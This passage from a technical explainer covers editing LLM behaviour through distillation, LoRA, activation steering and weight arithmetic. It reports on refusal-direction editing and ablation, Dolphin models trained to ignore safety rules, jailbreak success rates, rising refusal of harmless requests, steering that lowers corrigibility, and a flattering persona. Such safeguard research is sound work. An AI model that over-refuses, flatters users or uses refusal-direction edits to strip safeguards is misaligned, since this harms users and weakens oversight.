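reverse KL = sum over all tokens of *S*(*y*) log(*S*(*y*)/*T*(*y*))

The untrained student's value is −0.21 + 0.83 + 0.54 = 1.16. Both measures are zero if the student matches the teacher exactly, but they can rank imperfect students differently. Forward KL weights each token by how often the teacher uses it. It is lower for student B, because A gives almost no probability to a continuation that the teacher sometimes produces. Reverse KL weights each token by how often the student uses it. It is lower for A, because B still offers further help five times as often as the teacher does.

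Researchers call reverse KL mode-seeking because it favours a student that keeps to the teacher's most likely outputs. *Decomposed On-Policy Distillation for Vision-Language Reasoning* (2026) argues that this suits a student too small to reproduce everything the teacher does. Forward KL would push such a student to spread its probability too widely, which can lead to implausible reasoning. But concentrating on the most likely outputs may leave the student's answers less varied than the teacher's.

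The owner also has to decide whether to train on answers written by the teacher (off-policy distillation) or by the student (on-policy distillation). *Instruct, Not Answer* (2026) explains that a student trained only on teacher text can reach kinds of unfinished answers that the teacher rarely produces, and has not learned how to continue them. In the Canberra example, the student may already be three sentences into the history of the city. Few of the teacher's answers contain such a passage, so they don't show how to end one. In on-policy distillation, the teacher assigns probabilities to the next token of the student's unfinished answer, and these favour stopping.

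Papers often pair reverse KL with the student's text and forward KL with the teacher's, but other combinations are possible. *Adaptive Teacher Exposure for Self-Distillation in LLM Reasoning* (2026) uses forward KL on the student's text and limits extreme loss values to keep training stable. When *CRISP* tried forward KL on the student's text, accuracy fell almost to zero within about 100 steps. The paper attributes this to its unusual practice of regularly replacing the teacher with a copy of the student, so the result does not show that forward KL is unstable in general.

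### Training a small update with LoRA

Training can change every weight in the model, but a common alternative is to train a LoRA adapter. For each chosen weight matrix *W*, the training software leaves *W* as it is and learns two thin matrices, *B* and *A*:

*W*′ = *W* + *BA*

A matrix with 4,000 rows and 4,000 columns has 16 million entries. If *B* has 4,000 rows and 8 columns, and *A* has 8 rows and 4,000 columns, the two have 64,000 entries in total, or 0.4% as many. The shared dimension of 8 is called the rank, and the update can change the matrix's output along at most eight directions. The owner can store *B* and *A* as a separate file, or add *BA* to *W* once and save an ordinary checkpoint.

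Ablation has the same form as a LoRA update of rank one. The edit *W* − *dd*ᵀ*W* equals *W* + *BA* with *B* = −*d* and *A* = *d*ᵀ*W*. For the two-number matrix used to illustrate ablation, *B* is the column (−0.6, −0.8) and *A* is the row (0.6, 1.4). In ablation *d* determines all these numbers, whereas LoRA training chooses them separately for each matrix. LoRA can also change matrices that read from the residual stream, which ablation does not edit.

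### From a long prompt to on-policy distillation

Context distillation began as a way to get rid of a long prompt. In *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment*, Askell, Bai and colleagues (2021) used a 4,600-word prompt to make models with up to 52 billion weights behave as assistants. The prompt consisted of 14 invented conversations in which an assistant was polite, helpful and accurate, and it took up space in every exchange.

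Training a model on the text of the prompt would not have had the same effect. Askell and colleagues illustrate this with a list of the numbers from 1 to 63. A model with the list in its prompt expects 64 next. A model trained on the list has learned that such lists are common, but does not expect its next text to begin with 64. They therefore trained the model, without the prompt, to match the probabilities that the original model gave with it:

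loss = KL(*p*₀(*X* | *C*) ‖ *p*(*X*))

Here *C* is the prompt, *p*₀ the original model, *p* the student and *X* a passage from a large general collection of text. This is forward KL, computed on text that neither the teacher nor the student wrote. The distilled models produced about as little toxic text as the prompted ones. People who compared answers from the two kinds of model preferred the prompted models about 53% of the time, which the researchers regard as weak evidence that distillation slightly worsens the answers.

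Snell and colleagues extended the method from general behaviour to specific tasks. They gave the teacher a description of each task and a few examples, and gave the student only the raw input. The teacher scored 43.4 on overlap with reference answers, and distillation raised the student's score from 9.0 to 34.7. This closed about three-quarters of the gap, with inputs about one-eleventh as long as the teacher's.

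In *On-Policy Context Distillation for Language Models*, Ye, Dong and colleagues (2026) combined the idea with training on the student's own answers. One of their experiments used a system prompt written to improve answers to medical questions. The student answered training questions without the prompt, and the loss was the reverse KL to a teacher that had it. Training lasted 50 steps of 128 answers each, or 6,400 answers. These are the results on 500 other questions:

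| Model | No prompt | With the prompt | Off-policy distillation | On-policy distillation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 68.4% | 72.2% | 75.2% | 76.7% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 59.4% | 66.4% | 71.0% | 76.3% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 46.4% | 52.6% | 58.5% | 62.3% |

On-policy distillation did best each time, although in a similar test with a safety prompt the two methods performed almost equally well for Llama 3.2 3B. Off-policy distillation used both the teacher's text and forward KL, so the comparison cannot separate the effect of the text from that of the loss. The students did better than the prompted models, perhaps because they were trained on questions from the same collection as the test questions.

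After distillation, a model that performs well without the instruction may perform worse when the instruction is added back. *When Context Returns* (2026) tested this in 14 combinations of model and task after on-policy distillation. In eight of them, restoring the old context lowered accuracy and often turned correct answers into wrong ones. An owner who has distilled brevity into a model should therefore also test it on prompts that still ask for brevity.

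### An experiment with brevity

*CRISP* is the closest of these experiments to the running example, although it shortens mathematical reasoning rather than conversation. The training set contained about 13,600 competition problems without their answers. For each problem, the student wrote one solution, and training reduced the reverse KL between the student and the same model instructed to be direct and skip unnecessary steps. The published results come from models trained for 99 steps of 32 problems each, which covers only about 3,200 of the problems.

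The table shows the results for two sizes of Qwen3. The first three tests are in mathematics, and AIME is much harder than MATH-500. GPQA-Diamond contains graduate-level science questions, and MMLU covers many subjects.

| Test | Qwen3-8B accuracy: before, after | Reduction in length | Qwen3-14B accuracy: before, after | Reduction in length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 | 95.7%, 95.7% | 56.9% | 93.0%, 96.3% | 56.3% |
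| AIME 2024 | 76.2%, 72.9% | 32.9% | 75.0%, 73.8% | 37.5% |
| AIME 2025 | 70.4%, 58.8% | 28.4% | 69.2%, 62.9% | 32.1% |
| GPQA-Diamond | 61.5%, 58.5% | 36.2% | 62.2%, 61.9% | 39.7% |
| MMLU | 81.9%, 80.9% | 44.7% | 85.1%, 84.2% | 43.1% |

The training used only mathematics problems, but the models' answers to science and general-knowledge questions also became much shorter. Like the mathematics problems, these questions have a single correct answer, so the results do not show how the models would respond to a request for advice.

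The paper understates some of the losses. It describes accuracy on the science and general-knowledge tests as within about one point of the original, but the smaller Qwen model lost three points on GPQA-Diamond. That model also lost 11.6 points on AIME 2025, the largest drop in the table, although that test has only 30 problems. Giving the teacher a second instruction, not to shorten solutions to difficult problems too much, reduced this loss to 4.6 points but also roughly halved the saving on MATH-500, to 31.6%.

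How strongly the student learns the behaviour also depends on whether the teacher changes during training. Once the student is as brief as a fixed teacher, further training stops making it briefer. *CRISP* therefore replaces the teacher with a copy of the student every 50 steps, keeping the same instruction. With the cautious instruction, Qwen3-8B shortened its MATH-500 solutions by 18% under a fixed teacher and by 31.6% under a refreshed one. Refreshing the teacher after every step made training collapse. Even with the 50-step schedule, training for too long reduced accuracy, first on AIME and then on MATH-500.

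### Training a character

Character training is developers' term for shaping an assistant's general manner and apparent values. Large companies use it but do not publish full details. In *Open Character Training*, Maiya, Bartsch and colleagues (2025) released the first open implementation, with 11 personas, including a sarcastic one, a nonchalant one that keeps advice simple, and one that flatters the user. They trained each persona into Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen 2.5 7B and Gemma 3 4B using rank-64 LoRA adapters.

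Each persona had a "constitution", a list of about ten first-person statements. A larger teacher model, GLM 4.5 Air, answered a set of prompts with the constitution in its system prompt, and the student answered the same prompts without the constitution. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) then trained the student to make the teacher's answers more likely relative to its own. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2026) calls this kind of loss contrastive because it compares a better response with a worse one instead of only presenting text to imitate.

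In a second stage, Maiya and colleagues trained each distilled model on text it had generated about its own character. Each model wrote 10,000 answers to prompts such as a request for its biography, and held 2,000 ten-turn conversations with a copy of itself.

One test checked whether the persona lasted beyond a first reply. The original model answered a question, and the trained model was then asked to "tell me more". Another model tried to identify the persona from this second reply. On a scale where 1 is perfect, its identification score after distillation alone was 0.79 for Llama, 0.66 for Qwen and 0.84 for Gemma. After distillation and the second training stage, the scores were 0.95, 0.86 and 0.95.

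On average, the trained personas also held up better than personas created with a system prompt or activation steering when the models were instructed to stop role-playing. Steering was fairly robust in Llama and Gemma but not in Qwen. A judge model, GLM 4.5 Air, compared pairs of answers for coherence. It rated the trained model above the steered one in 78 to 94% of cases, and above the prompted one in about 90% of cases for Llama and Qwen but only 56.5% for Gemma. GLM 4.5 Air had also been the teacher, so its ratings may have been biased towards answers in its own style. Maiya and colleagues acknowledge that using models as judges risks circularity and suggest repeating the tests with people.

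### What a trained update can express

Distillation can teach a model a conditional behaviour, such as keeping answers short unless the user wants an essay, if the training examples include the condition. Ablation cannot do this because it treats every activation alike.

Snell and colleagues trained a student to choose among four classification tasks according to a number in its prompt, then reassigned the numbers and trained it again. When each number appeared only with texts from its own task, the student performed the right task with 68% accuracy given the right number and 61% given a wrong one, so it had mostly learned to recognise the kind of text. When they mixed the texts, accuracy was 70% with the right number and 16% with a wrong one, so the student was now following the number. Someone who wants short answers only to factual questions should likewise vary the topic and wording,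 and include requests for long answers. Otherwise the student may link brevity to some accidental feature of the factual questions.

A student can also learn from its teacher to vary a behaviour with the input, even when no written instruction asks for this. The models in *CRISP* shortened their answers to easy problems more than their answers to hard ones, even when the teacher's instruction did not mention difficulty. The teacher still wrote out the steps that a hard problem needs, so the student had less to cut.

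Training can also teach habits that extend over many steps, because the loss applies to each token in an answer. In the character experiment, the habit lasted into the next turn of the conversation. Snell and colleagues instead compressed many steps into one. Their teacher wrote out its working for sums of up to eight digits, and the student learned only the results. The student's accuracy without working rose from 0 to 94.7%.

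Distillation can also instil a new output format. In an example from *CRISP*, the prompt required a line beginning "Answer:". The original model left out that line and put its result in a box, while both distilled versions included the line. This is only one example, and the prompt had already specified the format.

Distillation can also add some knowledge, if the teacher already has it or is given it in its prompt. Ye and colleagues had a small Qwen model play Frozen Lake, a game in which the player crosses a grid without falling into a hole. The model wrote down lessons from its attempts, and the researchers put the most useful set in the teacher's prompt. Distillation raised the student's success rate without the lessons from 6.3% to 38.3%. The original model reached 31.4% with the lessons in its prompt. In a study by Snell and colleagues, a teacher with eight examples for each database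 wrote 28.2% of test queries correctly. Distillation raised the student's score from 0.3% to 27.9%, whereas ordinary training on the same examples raised it to 18.9%.

### When training weights is equivalent to steering

The relation between trained updates and activation steering has a precise form for small changes. *Weight Updates as Activation Shifts* derives it by comparing the effect of each on an MLP. A simple MLP with input *h* computes *W*₂φ(*W*₁*h*), where φ is a nonlinear function applied to each entry. If training changes the two matrices by small amounts Δ*W*₁ and Δ*W*₂, the output changes by approximately

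Δ*W*₂φ(*W*₁*h*) + *W*₂[φ′(*W*₁*h*) ⊙ (Δ*W*₁*h*)]

Here φ′ is the slope of φ and ⊙ means entry-by-entry multiplication. If the software instead adds a small vector Δ*h* to the input, the output changes by approximately

*W*₂[φ′(*W*₁*h*) ⊙ (*W*₁Δ*h*)]

The two brackets are equal when *W*₁Δ*h* = Δ*W*₁*h*. Since the right-hand side depends on *h*, the steering vector generally has to change with the input rather than stay constant. The other term, Δ*W*₂φ(*W*₁*h*), comes from the change to the output matrix and has no counterpart when steering acts on the MLP's input. Steering after the MLP can supply this term because it adds the vector directly to the output.

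The paper places its own intervention one step later, after the MLP's output has joined the residual stream at the end of a layer, or "block", so it also acts on what the attention module and earlier layers have contributed. In its linear form, this post-block steering replaces *h* with *h* + *VUh*, where *U* and *V* are thin trained matrices. Run-time ablation at that point is the special case *U* = *d*ᵀ and *V* = −*d*. Training can give *U* and *V* other values, so the intervention can also strengthen a component or convert one into another.

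On six tests of reading, common sense, mathematics and long nested lists, post-block steering came within 0.2 to 0.9 percentage points of full fine-tuning on average, while training about 0.04% as many parameters as the model has. A version with one constant vector per layer was 1.7 to 4.7 points behind, as expected if the useful change depends on the input. Post-block steering beat LoRA on the two models with about a billion weights. On Qwen3 4B, however, LoRA finished 0.8 points above full fine-tuning and post-block steering about 0.9 points below it, contrary to the abstract's claim of a consistent advantage over LoRA. These figures measure task accuracy, so they do not show how well the method would instil a style.

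The equivalence between weight training and steering holds only for small changes, and one structural difference remains at any size. A block returns *x* + *F*(*x*), where *x* is the residual stream and *F*(*x*) is the module's output. Training the module's output matrix changes only *F*(*x*), while linear steering after the block changes both terms together.

Suppose *x* is a single number and *F*(*x*) equals *x* when *x* is positive and zero otherwise. The total *x* + *F*(*x*) is 4 for the input 2 and −1 for the input −1. If the wanted outputs are 6 and −2, rescaling *F* alone cannot change the second output, because *F*(−1) is zero. Rescaling the total alone also fails, because the first output needs a factor of 1.5 and the second a factor of 2. But halving *F* and then doubling the total gives 6 and −2. *Weight Updates as Activation Shifts* therefore also trained LoRA and steering together.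 The combination often matched or beat either method alone, provided that the training forced the two updates to write in perpendicular directions. Without that constraint, they tended to learn the same change.

### Removing a behaviour with a teacher that lacks it

Distillation can also remove a behaviour. To stop a model from opening its answers with praise, its owner can instruct the teacher to start with the substance of the answer. Suppose the student opens with "Great" with probability 0.60 and the teacher does so with probability 0.01. This token adds 0.60 × log(0.60/0.01) = 2.46 to the reverse KL, so training strongly reduces its probability. Ye and colleagues describe this effect for any token to which the student assigns a high probability and the teacher a low one.

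The other losses act less directly. The teacher's text never contains the unwanted opening, so under cross-entropy "Great" becomes less likely only because other openings become more likely. DPO does use the unwanted answer, as the rejected answer in each pair.

Snell and colleagues trained a student model to imitate a teacher that was instructed to finish negative film reviews on a positive note. After distillation, the student's average sentiment score without the instruction rose from 0.24 to 0.96. When the teacher's instruction was neutral, the student scored 0.34. Maiya and colleagues found that character training weakened traits that the constitution did not mention. For example, models trained to be loving became less inclined to act arrogantly.

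The training prompts have to bring out the habit, because on-policy training can correct only what the student writes. The teacher also has to be free of the habit. If one in ten of its answers still opens with praise, a student that matches it perfectly will do the same. The owner can rewrite the teacher's instruction, filter its answers, or use a teacher that has already lost the habit through ablation or unlearning (training a model to lose a capability or a piece of knowledge). In the last case, the student learns from the edited model's outputs but does not inherit its weights.

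## Why a direct edit removes more easily than it adds

To ablate a behaviour, an editor needs to know only its direction. To strengthen one, the editor must also decide how much of it the model should have. The owner of the long-winded chat model wants to strengthen brevity, so they must decide how brief its answers should be.

### Three operations on the same direction

Let *d* be the brevity direction and *h* an activation. The table compares projection, the operation used in ablation, with two ways of strengthening a behaviour. The last three columns show the component along *d* after each operation, for activations where it was originally 2, 0 or −1. For example, if *d* = (0.6, 0.8), the activations (2, 1), (0.8, −0.6) and (−1, −0.5) have these original components.

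| Operation | Formula | Starting from 2 | Starting from 0 | Starting from −1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Projection | *h* − *d*(*d*ᵀ*h*) | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Amplification, *a* = 0.5 | *h* + *a*·*d*(*d*ᵀ*h*) | 3 | 0 | −1.5 |
| Constant addition, *s* = 1 | *h* + *s*·*d* | 3 | 1 | 0 |

Amplification and constant addition have the same effect on the activation that starts at 2, so an editor who tests only prompts that already produce short answers could not tell them apart. They differ in the other two columns. Amplification multiplies the component by 1 + *a*, so zero stays at zero and a negative component becomes more negative. Glass and colleagues point out that amplification cannot induce a feature that is not already present.

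In the invented brevity measurements, prompts for brief answers had a mean component of 6.4, and prompts for long ones 1.4. Amplification with *a* = 0.5 raises these to 9.6 and 2.1, so the long answers move only slightly towards brevity. Adding the difference-of-means vector *v*, which has length 5, raises the long prompts' mean to 6.4, the original mean for brief prompts.

If the two means were instead 3.6 and −1.4, their difference would still be 5 and *v* could be the same, but amplification would change the long prompts' mean to −2.1 and probably make those answers longer. An editor therefore has to compare the mean components with zero before amplifying a direction.

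Projection and amplification both add a chosen multiple of the component already present in an activation. *Unsupervised Concept Vector Extraction for Bias Control in LLMs* (2025) uses edits of this kind to reduce social bias. Some inputs produce more bias than others, so adding the same constant to all of them would correct some too much and others too little. A multiple of −1 removes the whole component from each activation, whatever its size.

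The main advantage of removal is that the activation determines how much to take away, but not how much of a missing behaviour to add.

### Stopping one behaviour without starting another

Wang, Miehling and colleagues explain that ablating a direction tests whether it is necessary for a behaviour, while adding it tests whether it is sufficient.

*Broken Symmetry in LLM Refusal* (2026) found that removing the estimated refusal direction often weakened refusal, but adding it did not reliably produce a coherent refusal. In Qwen 2.5 7B, adding the direction at moderate strength reduced the share of requests the model answered from 100% to 0%. Explicit refusals reached 84% only at four times that strength, so some of the outputs at the lower strength were neither answers nor refusals. Arditi and colleagues did, however, get models to refuse harmless requests by adding a vector.

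*Automated Attribution Graph Interpretation via Probe Prompting* (2025) reports a similar pattern for factual answers. To replace one answer with another, the researchers suppressed the internal features behind the original and strengthened those behind the replacement. Most often, the original answer disappeared but the replacement did not appear. Suppression worked with any set of features that covered the mechanism behind the original answer, whatever those features represented, but promoting the replacement required features that encoded that specific answer.

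The same problem could mislead someone trying to make a model's answers shorter. An edit that damages the model may make it stop before finishing an answer, which also lowers the token count. The owner has to check that the shorter answers are still complete.

But weakening a trait is not always easier than strengthening it. Zhu and Khalili steered a model in both directions on two traits and measured the change in the gap between its probabilities for two answer options. With fixed vectors from two standard methods, they reduced sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear) by 0.036 and 0.040 but increased it by only 0.005 and 0.007. The same methods reduced corrigibility (willingness to accept correction) by only about 0.03 but increased it by 0.37 and 0.39.

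One possible explanation is that a model that rarely chooses the corrigible answer has little room to become less corrigible, but the results do not show whether this is the reason. *What Can We Actually Steer?* also reviews research in which models were easier to steer one way than the other and the vectors for some concepts had the opposite of the intended effect. Removal has the clearest advantage when the edit scales an existing component. When the editor adds a constant, whether removal is easier depends on the trait and the model.

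### What happens when an edit is repeated

Accidentally running an ablation script a second time on the same checkpoint has no further effect, because the first run already set the component along *d* to zero. Running an amplification script with *a* = 0.5 twice multiplies each matrix's output along *d* by 1.5 × 1.5 = 2.25. Running constant addition twice adds 2*s* instead of *s*.

Run-time software also often repeats the same operation within a single pass through the model, applying it after every layer to everything that has accumulated in the residual stream. An edit to the output matrices changes each module's contribution only once, as the module writes it. The table shows the component along *d* after ten layers in two simple cases, with *a* = 0.5.

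| Case | No edit | Edited output matrices | Run-time amplification after each layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| The embedding writes 1 and the layers write nothing | 1 | 1.5 | 57.7 |
| The embedding writes nothing and each layer writes 1 | 10 | 15 | 170 |

The 57.7 in the top row is 1.5¹⁰. If the software amplified after every attention module and every MLP, ten layers would involve 20 multiplications, and the factor would be about 3,300. So, as with partial ablation, a value of *a* that works in a run-time experiment can be quite wrong for editing the weights.

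The table assumes that each module computes the same *z* as before, but later modules read the amplified stream, which may change their *z*. Suppose that each of ten layers normally writes back a fifth of the component it reads. A component of 1 from the embedding would grow to 1.2¹⁰ = 6.2 in the original model. In the edited model, it would start at 1.5 and grow by a factor of 1.3 per layer, reaching 20.7. The edit would multiply the final component by 3.3 instead of 1.5.

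A component that grows too large can leave the rest of the activation with little influence. The activation (2, 1) has a component of 2 along *d* and a part of length 1 at right angles to it. Multiplying the component by 57.7 makes it 115, so the other part, which may contain the topic of the conversation, is less than 1% of the vector's length. When a module normalises its copy of the stream, it shrinks both parts. This may help explain why strong amplification can produce incoherent text, as it did in preliminary tests by Glass and colleagues.

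Constant addition grows more slowly. Adding *s*·*d* after each of ten layers raises the component by 10*s*, apart from any response by later layers. For this operation, the run-time and weight versions also agree exactly at any strength. If a module adds *Wz* to the stream *x*, then

(*x* + *Wz*) + *s*·*d* = *x* + (*Wz* + *s*·*d*)

Adding a constant has the same effect whether the software adds it to the stream or the module includes it in its output. The difficulty is where to store it. The proof of equivalence for ablation, by contrast, requires removing the same direction completely throughout the model.

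### Whether a constant fits into the weights

Glass and colleagues state that a constant offset cannot be absorbed into the weights, because it does not depend on the activations. Zhu and Khalili give formulas for absorbing one. These claims are compatible because they refer to different parts of a layer.

A matrix alone can't add a constant *s*·*d* to the output for every input, because it always maps an input of zero to zero. If the module also has a bias, so that it computes *Wz* + *b*, replacing *b* with *b* + *s*·*d* adds the constant without changing *W*.

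Zhu and Khalili derive this as part of a more general method. They first train a probe, a function *f* that scores how strongly an activation expresses a concept, then move the activation in the direction in which the score rises fastest:

*T*(*x*) = *x* + α∇*f*(*x*)

Here ∇*f*(*x*) is the gradient, the vector that points in this direction, and α sets the strength. Their probe is quadratic:

*f*(*x*) = *x*ᵀ*W*ₚ*x* + *w*ₚᵀ*x* + *b*ₚ

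The matrix *W*ₚ is symmetric, *w*ₚ is a vector and *b*ₚ a number. The gradient is 2*W*ₚ*x* + *w*ₚ, so the move consists of a part that depends on the activation and a constant part. For a layer with the output *Wz* + *b*, the new weights are

*W*′ = (*I* + 2α*W*ₚ)*W*

*b*′ = (*I* + 2α*W*ₚ)*b* + α*w*ₚ

The three operations in the first table are special cases of moving an activation up or down the gradient of a score. Constant addition follows the gradient of the score *d*ᵀ*x*, which rises at the same rate everywhere. Amplification follows the gradient of ½(*d*ᵀ*x*)². This score is lowest where the component along *d* is zero and rises on both sides, so amplification enlarges a positive or negative component but has no effect when the component is zero. Projection moves down the same gradient and stops exactly where the component is zero.

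Zhu and Khalili's Proposition 1 states that, for any *f* with continuous second derivatives and any nonzero α, the map *T*(*x*) = *x* + α∇*f*(*x*) is affine if and only if *f* is a polynomial of degree two or less. If *T* is affine, then ∇*f*(*x*) = (*T*(*x*) − *x*)/α is affine too, so the second derivatives of *f* are constant and *f* has degree at most two. Conversely, the gradient of any such polynomial is affine, so *T* is too. A linear layer can store only affine maps, so for any more complicated score *f*, software has to compute the intervention while the model runs.

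The proposition covers only interventions that follow the gradient of a score, but other affine edits can also be folded into the weights. For example, *h* + *e*(*d*ᵀ*h*) reads the component of *h* along *d* and writes it along a different direction *e*. This edit is not a gradient step for any score, because the matrix of a gradient step is always symmetric, but it can be folded into a linear layer just as easily.

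The formulas assume that the layer has a bias that can hold α*w*ₚ. Zhu and Khalili do not discuss layers without biases, although they test Llama models, which leave biases out. In such a layer *b* is zero, so *b*′ = α*w*ₚ is a vector that the original checkpoint does not contain. The paper describes its result as a standard checkpoint that existing software can load. This is true of the edited matrices, but it is true of the added vector only if the model's format allows for a bias.

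Absorbing the edit into a normalisation layer doesn't solve the problem. The paper's formula for RMSNorm adjusts the scaling factors but still leaves the term α*w*ₚ to be added, and RMSNorm has no bias parameter to store it.

The part of the edit that depends on the activation is also limited because, as Zhu and Khalili note, the residual stream passes between layers along a path with no weight matrix, so there is nowhere to store a multiplication of the whole stream. Ablation avoids this problem by editing every output matrix from the embedding onwards, so the component never enters the stream. Amplification has no equivalent fix, which is why the two versions in the ten-layer example differ so much. An edit to a single MLP also misses much of the stream. *Weight Updates as Activation Shifts* found that, in one Llama model, an MLP's output had only 40 to 70% of the magnitude of its layer's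 full output.

Zhu and Khalili tested whether adapting the push to each activation is worthwhile by comparing their method with a version that always used the average push. They scored answers to questions about common misconceptions by multiplying the share that were truthful by the share that were informative. Llama 2 7B scored 20.4% with the adaptive push and 13.5% with the average one. But a plain difference-of-means vector, which is also constant, scored 18.8%, so the gain over the simplest method was small in this model. The gain was larger in Gemma 3 12B, which scored 20.7% with the adaptive push and 16.4% with the difference-of-means vector.

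Moving a fixed vector into the weights saves little time. On Llama 3.1 8B, adding the vector at run time slowed text generation by about 0.3%.

### Rank-one safety injection

If a model has no biases, an editor can try to imitate a bias by changing the weight matrix *W* to *W* + *dr*ᵀ. For each input *z*, this adds *r*ᵀ*z* times *d* to the output, so the choice of *r* determines how much of *d* is added. A bias adds the same vector for every input, so the editor needs an *r* for which *r*ᵀ*z* is always about the same positive number.

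Abu Shairah, Hammoud and colleagues (2025), in *Turning the Spell Around*, use an edit of this form to make models refuse more harmful requests. They call it rank-one safety injection. From 50 pairs of harmful and harmless prompts they calculate a refusal direction *d* by difference of means, then change every output matrix:

*W*′ = *W* + α*dw̄*ᵀ

Here *w̄* is the average of the rows of *W*. For an average input, according to the paper, the edit adds a component proportional to *d*, which pushes the model towards refusal.

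This explanation is incomplete, because the push may be negative. Since *w̄* is the average row of *W*, *w̄*ᵀ*z* is the average of the entries of *Wz*. The push is α times this average, which need not be related to refusal. For example, if *W* has rows (1, 1) and (0, 1), then *w̄* = (0.5, 1). When *z* = (1, 1), *Wz* = (2, 1) and the push is 1.5α. When *z* = (1, −1), *Wz* = (0, −1) and the push is −0.5α, away from refusal. The push can also be negative for an average input.

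Glass and colleagues cite rank-one safety injection as a source for amplification, but the formulas differ. In amplification, the push is proportional to what the matrix already writes along *d*. In rank-one safety injection, the push depends on the mean entry, so the edit can push towards refusal even if the matrix writes nothing along *d*.

The method worked in the tests despite the gap in the explanation. Refusal of 550 harmful requests rose in all nine ordinary chat models, although several were already close to 100%. The largest increase was in Yi 6B, from 81.3% to 99.5%. The edited models also resisted many attempts to trick them. In one collection, the success rate of these attempts against Qwen 2.5 7B fell from 90.7% to 36.7%. The method may work because the pushes from many matrices add up to a movement in the right direction even if some of them are negative, but these results do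 not show whether this is the reason.

As a side effect, some models refused more harmless requests. Compliance with 512 ordinary instructions fell in seven of the nine models, usually by less than two percentage points. In the smallest, Qwen 2.5 0.5B, it fell from 98.6% to 91.4%. Abu Shairah and colleagues point out that small models' refusal of harmful requests still rose by more than their compliance with harmless ones fell, by 8.9 points compared with 7.2 for this model. But if 1% of 10,000 requests were harmful, the edited model would refuse about 9 more harmful requests and about 710 more harmless ones.

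*AlphaSteer* (2025) addresses this problem at run time by learning a matrix that maps each activation to a push. The method restricts the matrix to directions that are absent from a collection of activations on harmless requests, so the push is exactly zero for those activations and their linear combinations. For example, if the harmless activations were all multiples of (1, 0), the push could depend only on the second entry. A new kind of harmless request may still trigger a push.

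Abu Shairah and colleagues also tested what happens when the behaviour is weak or largely missing. They used four Dolphin models, whose developers had trained them to ignore safety rules. To find a refusal direction, the researchers gave each model a system prompt telling it to refuse harmful requests. They measured the direction with this prompt in place, edited the weights, and removed the prompt before testing. For comparison, they repeated the procedure without the prompt. The table shows the percentage of harmful requests each model refused.

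| Dolphin 3.0 model | Before the edit | Direction measured with the prompt | Direction measured without the prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B | 23.5% | 46.0% | 18.4% |
| Qwen 2.5 3B | 50.0% | 86.0% | 33.6% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 65.8% | 100.0% | 88.9% |
| Mistral 24B | 64.4% | 92.0% | 47.8% |

Without the prompt, the edit reduced refusal in three of the four models. In the Qwen model, the activations for harmful and harmless requests overlapped heavily without the prompt, so the difference between their averages was a poor guide to refusal. The results suggest that a direct edit can make a prompted behaviour permanent, but only if the model can already show that behaviour when prompted. Context distillation from the same model has a similar requirement.

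A direction can also come from another model whose residual stream has the same width. Abu Shairah and colleagues exchanged directions between the 14-billion- and 32-billion-weight versions of Qwen 2.5. The trick requests mentioned above succeeded against the smaller model 81.2% of the time before any edit, 43.9% with its own direction and 34.5% with the larger model's. The larger model did better with its own direction. Both models already refused many harmful requests, so the exchange does not show that an editor can import a behaviour that the receiving model lacks.

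### Adding and subtracting trained changes

Weight arithmetic can strengthen or weaken a behaviour without requiring the editor to find a direction in the residual stream. Instead, the editor trains a copy of the model and calculates how its weights changed. *Editing Models with Task Arithmetic* (2022) calls this difference a task vector:

τ = θ(trained) − θ(original)

θ(new) = θ + λτ

Here θ stands for all the weights of a model, and λ sets the strength and sign of the change. Suppose training for brevity changes one weight from 2.0 to 2.3, so its entry in τ is 0.3. Adding half of τ to the original model gives 2.15. Subtracting all of τ gives 1.7, which moves the weight away from 2.3.

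Subtraction can also remove a habit. The owner of a model that praises every question could train a copy to praise even more, then subtract the resulting task vector from the original. *Model Merging in the Era of Large Language Models* (2026) describes a refined version, Elastic Weight Removal, for reducing invented claims. Researchers train a copy on invented claims and subtract its changes, taking into account how important each weight is.

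A weight change can be added or subtracted, but the two may not work equally well. A transformer's output is not a linear function of its weights, so reversing the change in the weights does not necessarily reverse the change in behaviour. *Model Merging in the Era of Large Language Models* warns that combining task vectors can produce behaviours that a simple linear model would not predict. Adding several task vectors works best when they are nearly perpendicular, since otherwise they interfere with one another.

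A single task vector also contains everything else the training changed, such as the model's familiarity with the topics in the examples. Contrastive weight steering reduces this problem by training two copies, one to show the behaviour and one to show its opposite, and using the difference between their weights. Changes that both copies share cancel, much as shared features of the prompts cancel in difference of means. If the behaviour is brevity, the editor could train one copy on short answers and the other on long answers to the same questions.

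Kasliwal, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *C-Δθ Circuit Restricted Weight Arithmetic for Selective Refusal*, add a restriction on where the weights may change. Their aim is to make a model refuse one category of request, such as help with crime, and still answer harmless questions on the same subject. They first estimate which parts of the MLP output matrices contribute most to refusal. Then they train two copies, one towards refusing and one towards complying, and allow only the selected weights to change, fewer than 5% of the total. The final model is

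θ′ = θ₀ + α(θ₊ − θ₋)

where θ₀ is the original model, θ₊ the refusing copy and θ₋ the complying one. Once both copies exist, the editor can try different values of α without further training.

The researchers compared this edit with other methods, tuning each to refuse a similar share of harmful requests. One was activation steering, which in this test added a constant refusal vector to every activation. Another, conditional steering, added it only when a classifier flagged the request. These are the results for crime-related requests with Llama 3.1 8B:

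| Method | Harmful requests refused | Harmless requests refused |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 42.2% | 1.2% |
| Activation steering | 84.6% | 25.0% |
| Conditional steering | 81.8% | 1.8% |
| Contrastive weight steering of all MLP output matrices | 86.0% | 15.4% |
| Circuit-restricted edit | 83.6% | 2.6% |

The constant vector made the model refuse a quarter of the harmless requests, because it pushed every activation equally. Restricting where the weights could change reduced unwanted refusals from 15.4% to 2.6%, and the model still refused almost as many harmful requests. Conditional steering was just as selective here but less reliable elsewhere. Llama 3.2 1B with conditional steering refused 48.6% of the harmless requests in the same category. Conditional steering also needs extra code at run time.

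Kasliwal and colleagues also combined edits for two or three categories in Llama 3.2 3B, and the results stayed within about two percentage points of those for the separate edits. This suggests that the edits interfered little with one another, although the test covered only one model.

Even with training, some refusals were not easy to add. After the circuit-restricted edit, the six models refused 26.0 to 65.0% of the targeted requests for legal advice, and one model refused only 14.2% of those for health advice. The paper's summary gives a maximum of 12.8% for unwanted refusals of harmless requests, but the detailed results include a rate of 15.8%, for legal questions put to Gemma 2 9B.

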